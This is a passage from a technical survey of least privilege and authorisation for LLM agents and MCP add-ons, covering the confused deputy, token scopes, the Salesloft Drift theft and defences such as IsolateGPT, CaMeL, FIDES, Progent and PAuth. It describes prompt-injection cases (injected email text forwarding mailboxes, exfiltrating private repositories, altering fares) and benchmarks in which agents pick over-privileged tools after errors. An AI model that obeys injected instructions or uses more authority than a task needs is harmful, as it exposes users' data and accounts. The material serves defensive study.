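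*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) explains the difference between permission and authority with two programs, Alice and Bob. Alice may read a password file and send messages to Bob, which has no permission to read the file. If Alice sends Bob copies of the file, Bob still has authority to read it. Bob's authority therefore depends on Alice's behaviour as well as on the permissions. An analyst who knows nothing about Alice's behaviour must assume that Bob can get the whole file, while one who has checked Alice's code may be able to set a tighter limit.

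A language model is in Alice's position towards every add-on whose text it reads. Ingrid's calendar plugin has no permission to send mail, but her assistant does, and text from the plugin may lead the assistant to send some. Since nobody can guarantee how the model will respond, the safe assumption is that the plugin's authority extends to everything the assistant's tools can do. A conventional program that refuses to send mail to unfamiliar addresses behaves predictably, so an analyst can rely on it to limit the plugin's authority.

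### Least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gave the classic statement of least privilege, which is that programs and users should have only the privileges their job requires. The main reason it gives is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces unintended interactions between privileged programs and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse.

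Interactions matter when add-ons share a context. With ten add-ons, each can receive data from the other nine, so removing one add-on's unneeded ability to send data out can make up to nine of these pairings much less useful to a thief.

The same page recommends denying access by default and listing what is allowed. A mistake in such a list usually blocks something legitimate, and users soon complain, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, possibly unnoticed.

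Miller and Shapiro point out that "least privilege" could mean least permission or least authority, and that the two differ enormously. The add-on that can only read Ingrid's mail may have the least permission it needs for its job, but it still has authority over her account at the shop.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute. The compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX and recorded usage statistics there in a file called STAT. To let it do so, Tymshare's staff gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in SYSX.

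Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer gave the name of BILL, a file in SYSX that held Tymshare's billing information. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because of the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information. The compiler had acted as a confused deputy, a program that is led to use its authority for someone who lacks that authority.

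Hardy considers several repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler could reject any file name in SYSX, but some customers might have legitimate access to files there. It could reject BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and the staff would have to change the compiler whenever they added one. The debugging output code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became unsafe only when the staff granted the licence.

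The problem arose because the compiler had authority from both the customer and the licence and could not specify which it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, and the command did not extend easily to rights over things other than files.

### Ambient authority and capabilities

When a program on Tymshare's system named a file, the operating system checked whether any of the program's rights covered it. Security researchers call such rights ambient authority because they are available for every request the program makes, whatever the reason.

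A capability combines the name of an object with the right to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder define it as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may have access to the object it names. With capabilities, the compiler would have held a ticket for STAT, and the customer would have supplied one for the debugging file. The customer would have had no ticket for BILL and so could not have supplied one.

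Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that can copy a file. `cp` receives the names of two files, and because the user might type any name, it needs the right to open every file the user can open. `cat` can do the same job with two files that the shell has already opened, so it needs no other access. Common operating systems still run `cat` with all the user's rights, though they could safely remove most of those rights for this job.

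Most tools for language models work like `cp`, which takes file names as text and opens the files with the user's permissions. A typical mail tool takes an address as text and sends the message there. The host application could instead give the tool a capability that only lets it reply within one conversation. A stranger can write an address in an email, but can't create a capability by writing text.

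Capabilities solve less of the problem for a language model than they would have for Hardy's compiler. The compiler's programmers knew that statistics belonged in STAT, and a capability would have let them express this in code. A language model decides what to do as it runs, based partly on what it has just read. If it holds one capability to read Ingrid's contracts and another to reply to a supplier, an injected sentence may lead it to send the supplier the contracts. Capabilities therefore help most when the host application chooses them from the user's request, before the model has read anything written by a stranger.

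### A deputy that stays confusable

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix a language model, because it has no built-in way to tell instructions from data.

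He advises designers to reduce both the chance of an attack and its impact. They should assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can call, and should limit those tools with ordinary software rather than rely on keeping malicious text away from the model. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use of a language model. The advice still holds for newer models, since even the most resistant one in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests occasionally failed.

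David C also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger who writes to Ingrid cannot search her mailbox, so her assistant should not be able to either while it handles the stranger's email. This rule would have stopped EchoLeak, in which Copilot had an outsider's email and the company's internal data in the same context. It would also stop Ingrid's assistant from using the company's files to answer a customer's question, so a usable product needs exceptions, and an attacker will look for them.

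### Inherited rights, shared keys and access tokens

Local MCP servers and code editor extensions usually inherit the rights of the person who runs them. Miller and Shapiro's example from 2003 is the card game Solitaire, which needs a window and perhaps one file for a saved game but can also search the player's email. A local unit converter today likewise has more access than it needs.

A server with many users often reaches its database with a single service key, which doesn't identify the person behind each request. Suppose a company's holiday-booking assistant has a key that can read every employee's record. The database will return any record the assistant requests, so only the assistant can prevent one employee from reading another's data. An employee who misleads the assistant can use the key's full authority.

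*MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a similar failure with a server that was meant only to read data and produce reports, but whose database key had administrator rights. Malicious text in the agent's context led the server to delete a table of users' names and email addresses, and the database log recorded a normal operation by an authorised account. Giving each server its own account with narrow permissions would prevent this, but someone has to set up and coordinate the accounts, and many servers accept whatever key the user already has.

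An access token's scopes define what its holder may do, and they can be very broad. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding agent connected to GitHub with an older type of token. The token lets the agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. Summarising the open issues in one repository needs two read-only tools. A newer, narrower token would have prevented the 2025 theft from private repositories that Shen and colleagues describe, because the agent could not have opened those repositories.

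The Model Context Protocol's rules mainly limit where a token may be used. Authorisation is optional under the protocol, but remote servers that use it must accept only tokens issued for them. A server that needs to call another service must obtain a separate token rather than forward the one it received. Forwarding, or "token passthrough", would prevent the other service from telling which program was calling, and would let a thief use a token stolen from one server elsewhere. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* also requires servers that relay logins to another service to ask for the user's consent separately for each program that connects. Otherwise, an attacker's program could exploit consent the user gave to a different one.

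A token that satisfies these rules can still have far too wide a scope, and many servers don't use such tokens. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) identified 7,973 live remote servers, of which 30 per cent used OAuth and 29 per cent used fixed tokens or keys. Many of the others offered their tools without a login. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a separate audit of 414 servers on the public internet, found that 92 per cent lacked OAuth.

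The risk from a missing login depends on what the server can do. It may be harmless on a server that reports the weather, but *Exposed by Design* also counted 687 tools for running system commands without a login, across a larger pool of 640 servers. The count includes tools identified by their names and descriptions, so some may do less than described. If a tool does work as described, anyone who can reach the server can run commands with the server's authority.

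### The theft of Salesloft Drift tokens

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, held access tokens that connected Drift to those companies' accounts at Salesforce, a widely used database for sales and support. In August 2025, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers had stolen tokens and used them from about 8 to 18 August to copy data from many Salesforce accounts. They then searched the data for passwords and access keys to other services. Google estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

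With Drift's tokens, the attackers did not need to deceive the chatbot or find a flaw in Salesforce. The tokens gave Drift standing authority, which a component holds even when idle. Because they represented completed logins, stronger login checks for the customers' employees would not have helped. Narrower scopes would have reduced what the attackers could copy with each token, and shorter lifetimes would have reduced the time they had to do it. Okta, which sells login services, said the attackers failed to get into its Salesforce account because the account accepted connections only from approved network addresses.

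The customers had chosen to install Drift and had no dispute with Salesloft. In threat-model terms, outsiders gained the authority of an honest insider at hundreds of companies at once, because one supplier held all the tokens.

### The excess permissions of a mail-summary add-on

Shen and colleagues' examples of excessive permissions include mail-summary tools that can delete or send messages. Suppose Ingrid installs an add-on that writes a short digest of her new mail each morning. The digest covers the text of messages but not their attachments, yet the add-on requests full access to her mail account.

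| Permission held | Needed for the digest? | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Read new messages | Yes | Read confidential mail and password-reset links |
| Read older messages | No | Search years of mail for passwords |
| Open attachments | No | Copy contracts and other documents |
| Send messages | No | Send data out, or write to colleagues as Ingrid |
| Delete messages | No | Hide security warnings |
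| Change forwarding rules | No | Keep receiving her mail after she removes the add-on |
| Read the address book | No | Find more people to attack |

An add-on's excess permissions are the ones it holds but does not need. This add-on holds seven permissions and needs one of them, so six are excess. It also has the needed permission all day, although it works for only a few minutes.

Ingrid may not be able to remove all six. If her mail provider offers no read permission narrower than the whole mailbox, the add-on will keep its access to older messages and attachments. She can still remove the other four, including all that let the add-on change something or send data from her account.

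After the removals, the add-on's developer can still read new password-reset links. If the digest goes to Ingrid's assistant, an instruction in a stranger's email may reach a model that can send mail. Showing the digest directly to Ingrid, without putting it in the assistant's context, would close that route without changing any permission.

### Audits of excess permissions

Ma and colleagues made this kind of comparison for MCP servers that connect to databases. They began with 10,862 servers from two public collections and obtained the code of 254 that used common types of database. For each of the 254, they compared the rights requested in its setup instructions with the operations in its code, sorting both into reading, writing and administration.

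The instructions for 207 servers (81.5 per cent) called for a higher class of rights than the code appeared to use. For 47 servers, the instructions specified unrestricted or administrator-level rights, although 31 of these servers only read and added records. The instructions for one server recommended the most powerful type of account for reading three tables of descriptive data. The code of 46 servers also contained passwords or other login details.

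These figures describe the permissions developers recommend, and a careful user may grant fewer. The comparison also leaves out queries that a server receives only while running, so some servers may need more permissions than their code shows. Still, there seems to be little reason for a server that only reads three tables to be able to delete the whole database.

The practice of granting software more permissions than it needs is older than MCP and at least as common elsewhere. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examines 789 serverless applications, programs that a cloud provider runs on demand. Their developers had granted 538,390 permissions, but the analysis found that the applications needed only 1,896. Much of the excess came from wildcards, single entries that grant a whole family of permissions. In applications with wildcards, 98.7 per cent of the permissions were unnecessary, compared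 with 61.8 per cent in those without. The figure was 41.4 per cent for the few developers who wrote separate rules for each function.

Software can help an auditor draw up H, but working out N still requires someone who understands the task. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents a tool that scans a server's code for risky operations and can also run the server in isolation to observe its behaviour. In a test on nine deliberately vulnerable servers, scanning flagged the two written in Python but none of the seven in JavaScript, because the scanner could not yet analyse that language. Running the servers flagged all nine. The test included no harmless servers, so it does not measure false alarms.

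### Agents that choose stronger tools than they need

An agent that can choose among several permitted tools can also use more authority than a task needs. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question about a calendar, which the agent could answer with a tool that reads only the calendar or with one that also opens emails and files.

ToolPrivBench uses 544 simulated tasks to measure how often agents choose higher-privilege tools over ordinary ones. Each task comes with three ordinary tools and three higher-privilege tools, and any of the six can complete it. The ordinary tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection. An agent counts as over-privileged if it uses a higher-privilege tool within five turns while at least one ordinary tool remains untried.

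Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30 per cent of tasks. The rate was 64.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, but below 10 per cent for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Choosing a stronger tool was much more common after errors. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13 tasks, and after trying two in 35.

Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privilege. One such method cut the harmfulness score of a small Mistral model from 67.4 to 10.5 per cent, but its over-privilege rate fell only from 68.8 to 62.5 per cent. For a Qwen model, the over-privilege rate rose. This is understandable, because a request to check a calendar is harmless and the model has no reason to refuse it.

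In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues ran the same tasks on eight models. In some runs, they labelled each tool with its type of access (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. In others, they told the model to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry after errors, or gave it both the labels and this instruction. The first call to each ordinary tool always failed, and the second always succeeded.

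The table shows results for the five largest models. "Too early" means the agent used a stronger tool before trying all the ordinary ones, and "safely completed" means it finished the task without using a stronger tool.

| Model | Too early, no help | Too early, labels | Safely completed, no help | Safely completed, labels | Safely completed, instruction | Safely completed, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
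| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

Labels alone mostly delayed the use of stronger tools. In a task to publish one article, Qwen3.5 without labels tried an ordinary tool, received an error and switched to a stronger one. With labels, it tried each of the three ordinary tools once before using the same stronger one. With both the labels and the instruction, it retried the first ordinary tool, which worked.

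Claude's completion rates were low for a different reason. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped. This left the tasks undone, but Claude had not used any excess authority.

When the ordinary tools worked on the first try, two small Qwen models used a stronger tool in only 8.1 and 6.1 per cent of tasks, so for these models the benchmark largely measures how they react to errors. Labels kept most of their effect on both models when the researchers replaced 30 per cent of the costs with random numbers. This doesn't show that labels would withstand deliberate deception. A hostile developer could give a powerful tool a low cost, so someone other than the tool's author would have to set the labels.

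### Training a small model for restraint

In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model by current standards with about 4 billion parameters, to use less authority. They gave it 1,500 tasks involving system commands and MCP tools.

Each action receives a score from 0 to 1 on six dimensions: changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, affecting many things at once and leaving lasting effects. A list z_τ records the highest score on each dimension during a task, and z_req records the scores that the task justifies. The excess is

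Δ = max(z_τ − z_req, 0)

calculated separately for each dimension. If the user asks only for a suggested bug fix, the agent needs to read files but not change them. An agent that edits the file has used excess authority even if the edit is correct. The training rewarded completed tasks and penalised excess, including attempts that the environment blocked.

The researchers tested the model 2,896 times on 500 tasks kept out of training. Excess-authority errors fell from 132 (4.56 per cent) to 23 (0.79 per cent). Safe success, which also requires completing the task correctly, rose from 64.36 to 98.48 per cent. In percentage points, safe success rose about nine times as much as errors fell, so most of the rise came from the model becoming better at the tasks.

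The results were weaker outside the researchers' own environment. On ToolPrivBench, the over-privilege rate was 45.2 per cent before training and 45.0 per cent after it. A further 400 training tasks, half of them modelled on that benchmark, reduced the rate to 38.1 per cent, or to 26.7 per cent when the model was also instructed to use the least privilege. The headline model was also the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of tasks, its safe success rate was 97.6 per cent, compared with about 86 per cent for the other two. Training can make a model request less privilege, but Tu and Tu still recommend placing it behind permission checks and a sandbox.

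### Tasks that nobody can list in advance

Least privilege depends on someone knowing what access a job requires. This is easy for a mail digest, because the add-on does the same job every morning. A general-purpose agent is useful largely because its owner does not have to plan each task. The GitHub agent may summarise issues today and repair a failed build tomorrow, and if it finds halfway through the repair that it needs another repository, a narrow token stops the work. Asking the user to approve each request for more access is slow and gives limited protection, since users of one coding agent approved 93 per cent of such requests, according to a vendor's figure cited by Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa.

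Elastic least privilege is a proposal to let an agent's authority grow during a task and shrink again afterwards. The agent starts with a small baseline. It can gain more authority within limits set by its owner, but each addition expires and draws on a budget that refills slowly. Certain combinations are forbidden regardless of the remaining budget. In the proposal's example, one session may not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change or send things outside, a rule close to Willison's warning about the lethal trifecta.

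The charge per minute is

ρ = s × Σ h·w

where the sum covers everything the agent has borrowed. The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The multiplier s is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination already present in the session.

Suppose the agent has to repair a build in a public repository. It has already read issues written by strangers, so φ is 1/3 and s is 1.5. Borrowing the right to read the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Write access to a public repository adds another part of the forbidden combination, which raises s to 3, so holding both rights uses 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, and the repeated request raises this to about 14. If the agent reads for six minutes, then holds both rights for six minutes and returns them, it uses 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. Borrowing both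 rights from the start for 20 minutes would use 240.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa also simulate an attack in which an issue contains instructions for the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to eight private repositories but doesn't have enough budget left for a ninth. The system refuses the agent's request to publish, because publishing would complete the forbidden combination. It keeps refusing after the agent loses access to the private code, because the session's record shows that the agent may already have read it. The researchers chose the numbers to illustrate the design, so the simulation isn't evidence of how well it would work in practice.

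The proposal answers the objection that tasks are unpredictable, because not knowing tomorrow's task does not require giving the agent every permission today. But it depends on a separate program issuing all the agent's credentials. If a tool server keeps its own powerful key, as many database servers do, the budget does not limit what the agent can do with that key. Agents may also ignore the prices. The later experiment with labels suggests that showing prices often affects when an agent uses a stronger tool more than whether it uses one. The forbidden combinations and the budget would still apply, since the issuer enforces them outside the model.

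A budget limits how much authority an agent holds and for how long, but a theft can take seconds. An attacker could also use up the budget and leave the agent unable to do its owner's work. The forbidden combinations also block some legitimate tasks. A developer who wants an agent to read public bug reports and then move private code into a public repository would need to approve an exception and check that the request came from the task rather than from one of the reports.

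## Enforcing limits: isolation, data-flow rules and permission checks

A limit on an add-on's authority is reliable only if something other than the language model enforces it. Builders have three main ways to enforce limits outside the model. Isolation runs add-ons separately and controls how they communicate. Data-flow rules label each piece of data by its source and block calls that would use it in a forbidden way. Permission checks compare every tool call with a policy.

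Developers often have to add these controls themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common agent frameworks, found that they let developers choose which tools an agent has but do not check by default whether a particular call is authorised.

### Isolation

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) runs each add-on in a separate process with its own instance of the language model and its own memory. A central hub receives the user's request, picks an add-on and passes on the data it needs. If one add-on needs help from another, it sends a request through the hub in a fixed format, and the user has to approve the exchange. Ordinary software relays these messages, so injected text cannot change how the hub handles them.

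In one test, a user asked for the cheaper of two taxi rides, and one company's add-on contained an instruction to add $10 to its rival's fare. When both add-ons shared a context, the model followed the instruction. In IsolateGPT, the instruction reached only the model instance running the add-on that contained it, and the rival's fare stayed the same. Isolation also helped when there was no attack. A travel add-on requested any personal information already on record, and with a shared context the model sent it details of the user's heart surgery, which the user had given to a medical add-on. IsolateGPT asked the user for permission first. The user refused and then had to enter the travel details by hand.

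Wu and colleagues also ran 1,598 attacks using GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Without isolation, 20.2 per cent succeeded. With isolation, 7.6 per cent reached a dialog asking for the user's permission, which always carried a warning. The experiment recorded how often the dialog appeared but not what people chose, so the 7.6 per cent does not show how many attacks would have succeeded. IsolateGPT completed ordinary tasks as accurately as the shared version, and added less than 30 per cent to the running time for about three-quarters of requests.

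IsolateGPT is designed to prevent harm that arises when add-ons interact, and Wu and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within one add-on. But Ingrid's mail account alone combines private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out, so a hostile email could still mislead the model instance that handles her mail. IsolateGPT asks for consent before irreversible actions such as sending a message, so Ingrid would have to decide whether to allow it.

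An add-on's code needs a sandbox to limit what it can do to the computer, because separate contexts do not restrict this. OpenClaw can run tool calls in containers, but the security company Sophos notes that users have to turn this on, and that OpenClaw's documentation calls it "not a perfect security boundary". A sandbox also cannot check whether a permitted action is appropriate. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the agent is allowed to send email, an injected instruction can still make it send confidential data in a plausible message.

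### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google released as research software in 2025, tracks where data came from. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it as an implementation of Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern, in which a planning model decides which tools to use without reading untrusted text, and a second model with no tools processes that text.

Suppose Ingrid types, "Find the delivery date and contact address in the supplier's latest email. Put the date in my calendar and send the signed contract to that address." CaMeL would handle the request as follows.

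| Step | What happens | Label or check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The planning model turns Ingrid's words into a short program in a restricted form of Python | The plan depends only on Ingrid's request and the list of tools |
| 2 | The program fetches the email | CaMeL labels the text as coming from outside |
| 3 | The reading model extracts a date and an address | Both keep the email's label |
| 4 | The program asks to add the date to the calendar | The policy allows outside data in a private appointment, so the call runs |
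| 5 | The program asks to send the contract | The contract is confidential and the address came from outside, so CaMeL stops and asks Ingrid |

The supplier's email might contain an instruction to forward Ingrid's whole mailbox to a stranger. The instruction may mislead the reading model, but that model has no tool for forwarding mail, and the plan has no such step. An attacker who instead replaces the contact address with their own gets further, because the plan sends the contract to whatever address the email contains. The check in step 5 stops this attack unless Ingrid approves the address.

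CaMeL does not stop an attacker who gives a false delivery date. The reading model returns the false date in the correct format, the policy allows it in the calendar, and Ingrid misses the delivery. The label records where the date came from, not whether it is true. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case in which an email leads the reading model to return an empty summary. A stricter policy could refuse any call that contains outside data, but then the assistant could not send anyone a summary of an email.

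Fixing the plan in advance also rules out some useful requests. If Ingrid writes "do what Tom asks in his email", the planning model cannot choose the steps in advance, because they depend on what Tom asked for.

### Labels that change as the agent works

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model choose each step as it goes. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents.

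Each label has two parts. One records whether the data is trusted, and anything partly based on untrusted data counts as untrusted. The other lists who may read it. If Ingrid, Karin and Tom may read one document, and Karin, Tom and Lena may read another, the readers of a summary of both are

{Ingrid, Karin, Tom} ∩ {Karin, Tom, Lena} = {Karin, Tom}

FIDES can then enforce two rules. The agent may take a consequential action only if untrusted data did not influence the decision, and it may send data only to people on the data's list of readers.

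In some tasks, the planning model's next step depends on what a message contains. If Ingrid asks for a calendar entry whenever an email proposes a meeting, the planning model needs a yes-or-no answer about each email. FIDES can get this from a separate model that has no tools. An attacker may be able to control the answer, but a single "yes" is very unlikely to work as an injected instruction. The separate model then extracts the meeting's details into a variable that goes straight to the calendar tool, though the attacker can still invent a meeting.

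Both systems depend on correct labels. FIDES's guarantee covers only direct data flows, so someone who can see which tools the agent calls may be able to infer something about the private data that led to those calls.

### Permission checks on each call

A permission check examines the tool and its arguments, usually without tracing where the arguments came from. In Shi, He and colleagues' *Progent* (2025), a language model starts with only the user's task and the available tools, and writes rules for which calls the agent may make. Ordinary software then blocks any call that the rules do not allow.

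The model can propose changes as the agent learns more. If A(P) is the set of calls allowed by the current policy P, Progent automatically accepts a new policy P′ only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new policy needs approval only if it allows something that the old one blocked. A solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind exactly, compares the two policies.

Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. Progent's first policy allows only a search for her email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the model that writes the policy proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack, which needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy automatically narrows to allow Slack messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction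 to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this misleads both the agent and the policy-writing model, Progent would not automatically grant permission to forward mail, because that would expand the policy.

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) object in *MiniScope* that hand-written policies require security expertise and that a language model in charge of the limits offers no rigorous guarantee. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), MiniScope uses the fact that broad OAuth scopes contain narrower ones, then runs an optimisation program to choose among the remaining options by cost. More than one option may be minimal. For example, a task might be possible with either permission to read every folder or permission to read and edit one folder. Neither contains the other, so the choice depends on the costs somebody has assigned.

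Standard OAuth scopes usually leave out the details of a call. A scope can let an agent make bank transfers, but it does not limit the agent to sending $100 to Bob. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PAuth, in which each service derives the calls it should receive from the user's task. If the task is to pay a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account, Chase checks that the payment equals the balance divided by four, and Citi signs the balance so that the agent cannot alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi but not one of $101. A call outside the task requires the user's explicit approval.

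PAuth can limit an agent even after an attacker has taken it over, because the services do the checking. It assumes that the task is unambiguous, that the user has reviewed it carefully, and that each service has a language model that can translate the task correctly. Services would also have to adopt PAuth.

A series of permitted calls, such as many small payments, can add up to something the user would have refused. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists limits on such totals and enforcement while the agent runs among the main unsolved problems.

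### Attack success and task completion

Most of these systems have been tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office settings. The data that the tools return contains injected instructions. AuthBench extends AgentDojo with shopping tasks, and Agent Security Bench is a separate benchmark with ten kinds of agent.

| System | Model | Test | Successful attacks, without and with the system | Ordinary tasks |
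|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsolateGPT | GPT-4 | 1,598 attacks | 20.2% without; 7.6% reached a permission dialog | No loss |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 152 and 0 | 84% and 50% completed |
| Progent | GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 39.9% and 1.0% | Little change |
| Progent | GPT-4o | Agent Security Bench | 70.3% and 3.9% | Little change |
| PAuth | Four models | AuthBench | All 634 hostile calls blocked | All 100 tasks accepted |
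| CaMeL | Claude Sonnet 5 | AgentDojo | Not measured | 87% and 65% completed |

The FIDES completion rates are averages across the four settings. Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent, but the basic agent was subject to the same policy checks. FIDES's completion rate was about 34 percentage points lower than that of an unprotected agent. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES's policy blocks by design. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, used the variables better and completed 68 per cent of travel tasks, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-4o.

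The zero result for FIDES also depends on how the researchers set up the test. They labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, whereas a developer has to decide without knowing where attacks will come from. They also did not count attacks that only changed the text of an answer, so the result excludes harms such as those caused by a false delivery date.

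Progent's figures come from a demanding set-up in which the system automatically approved every proposed expansion of permissions. The guarantee that permissions can only narrow without approval therefore gave little protection in these tests. The initial policy alone cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5 per cent, and human review of every expansion cut it to zero. On the same benchmark, three detectors that look for injected text raised many false alarms and missed many attacks. In general, filters and detectors that block a fixed set of attacks do much worse against an attacker who can keep revising the wording.

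### Measuring the privilege a defence leaves open

AgentDojo's standard attack no longer distinguishes between defences on some current models. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tried the attack on an unprotected agent running a recent Claude model, and the attack failed. A defence could therefore score perfectly in such a test while allowing harmful calls that the agent happened not to make.

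Ajar therefore tests directly whether each defence would allow a given call. One AgentDojo task requires the agent to read a landlord's notice and raise a standing rent payment to 1,200. The agent needs a tool that updates standing payments, and an attacker could use the same tool to redirect another payment. A list of permitted tools cannot distinguish the two calls, because only their arguments differ.

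Sharma and colleagues generated 10,471 such tests from AgentDojo's tasks. They gave each unneeded call a weight for potential harm, from 1 for a reversible action such as reading the user's own data to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or other people. The leakage of a defence is

leakage = weight of the unneeded calls it allows / weight of all unneeded calls

A defence that allows three harmless reads and blocks one payment to a stranger has a leakage of 3/30, or 10 per cent, while one that blocks the reads and allows the payment has a leakage of 27/30, or 90 per cent.

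In the results below, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote each policy or plan, or judged each call. AC4A also has a model write a policy for each task. Permission Assistant and Claude Code's Auto mode use a model to judge each call separately.

| Defence | Leakage | Needed calls allowed | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96.1% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
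| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 30.1% | Not measured | 92.4% | 89.0% |

Progent and AC4A had almost the same leakage, but the agent completed 37 percentage points more tasks with Progent. A defence that makes the agent less useful therefore does not necessarily leak less. The differences in leakage between the first four defences are too small to rank them reliably. Progent's leakage falls to 3.4 per cent when the test counts each call at every stage of a task, because its policy narrows as the agent works.

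A simple list of the tools needed for each task had a leakage of 35.5 per cent, not much more than Auto mode's. But Auto mode rarely blocked legitimate work, and it was the only one of the five that Sharma and colleagues describe as already used in a product. They could score Auto mode only on calls its agent agreed to make, so its figures are not fully comparable with the others.

The leakage scores also depend partly on judgement. AgentDojo's own checks confirmed 27 per cent of the labels for needed and unneeded calls, and the rest came from the researchers' rules. If an agent found an unusual but legitimate way to complete a task, Ajar could count its calls as unneeded.

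### Who writes the policy

Developers write the rules and labels in FIDES, and CaMeL relies on policies written for particular tools. A developer can test such a policy before release, but an error in it affects every user until someone corrects it. Developers also cannot easily write rules for an add-on that a user installs later.

A language model can write a policy for each task, but its errors are less predictable, and enforcing the policy exactly does not correct them. In the rent task, Progent allowed the agent to make the correct update but also to set the rent to zero. AC4A allowed both actions when Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the policy and blocked both when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote it. Even with the same model and identical input, AC4A's leakage ranged from 9.6 to 13.6 per cent over three runs.

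Users know best what they want, but few can write a policy. PAuth uses the user's request as the policy, which works for a specific request such as "pay Bob $100" but less well for a vague one such as "sort out my bills". Progent lets an organisation add fixed rules that the model cannot override, such as a ban on certain tools. This way of dividing the work seems the most sensible, because the developer can write the few rules that should always hold and the model can narrow the remaining permissions for each task.

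Users will usually notice a policy that is too strict, because the task fails. In the rent task, for example, CaMeL blocked the correct update along with the wrong ones. Overly strict policies can weaken security if users respond by turning the defence off. A policy that is too loose may go unnoticed until an attacker exploits it.

### Approval prompts

All of these systems can pass difficult cases to the user, who may approve them out of habit. Sharma and colleagues argue in their paper on PAuth that people cannot check a stream of tool calls and so turn on automatic approval. This claim is plausible but is not a measurement. The 93 per cent approval rate that Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite does not show that users were careless, because most of the requests may have been legitimate.

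Rare attacks make careful checking hard to sustain. If an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 1,000 is hostile, a user who approves everything will be right 99.9 per cent of the time. They will approve a hostile request about once every 20 working days, and nothing in their daily experience would reveal the mistake.

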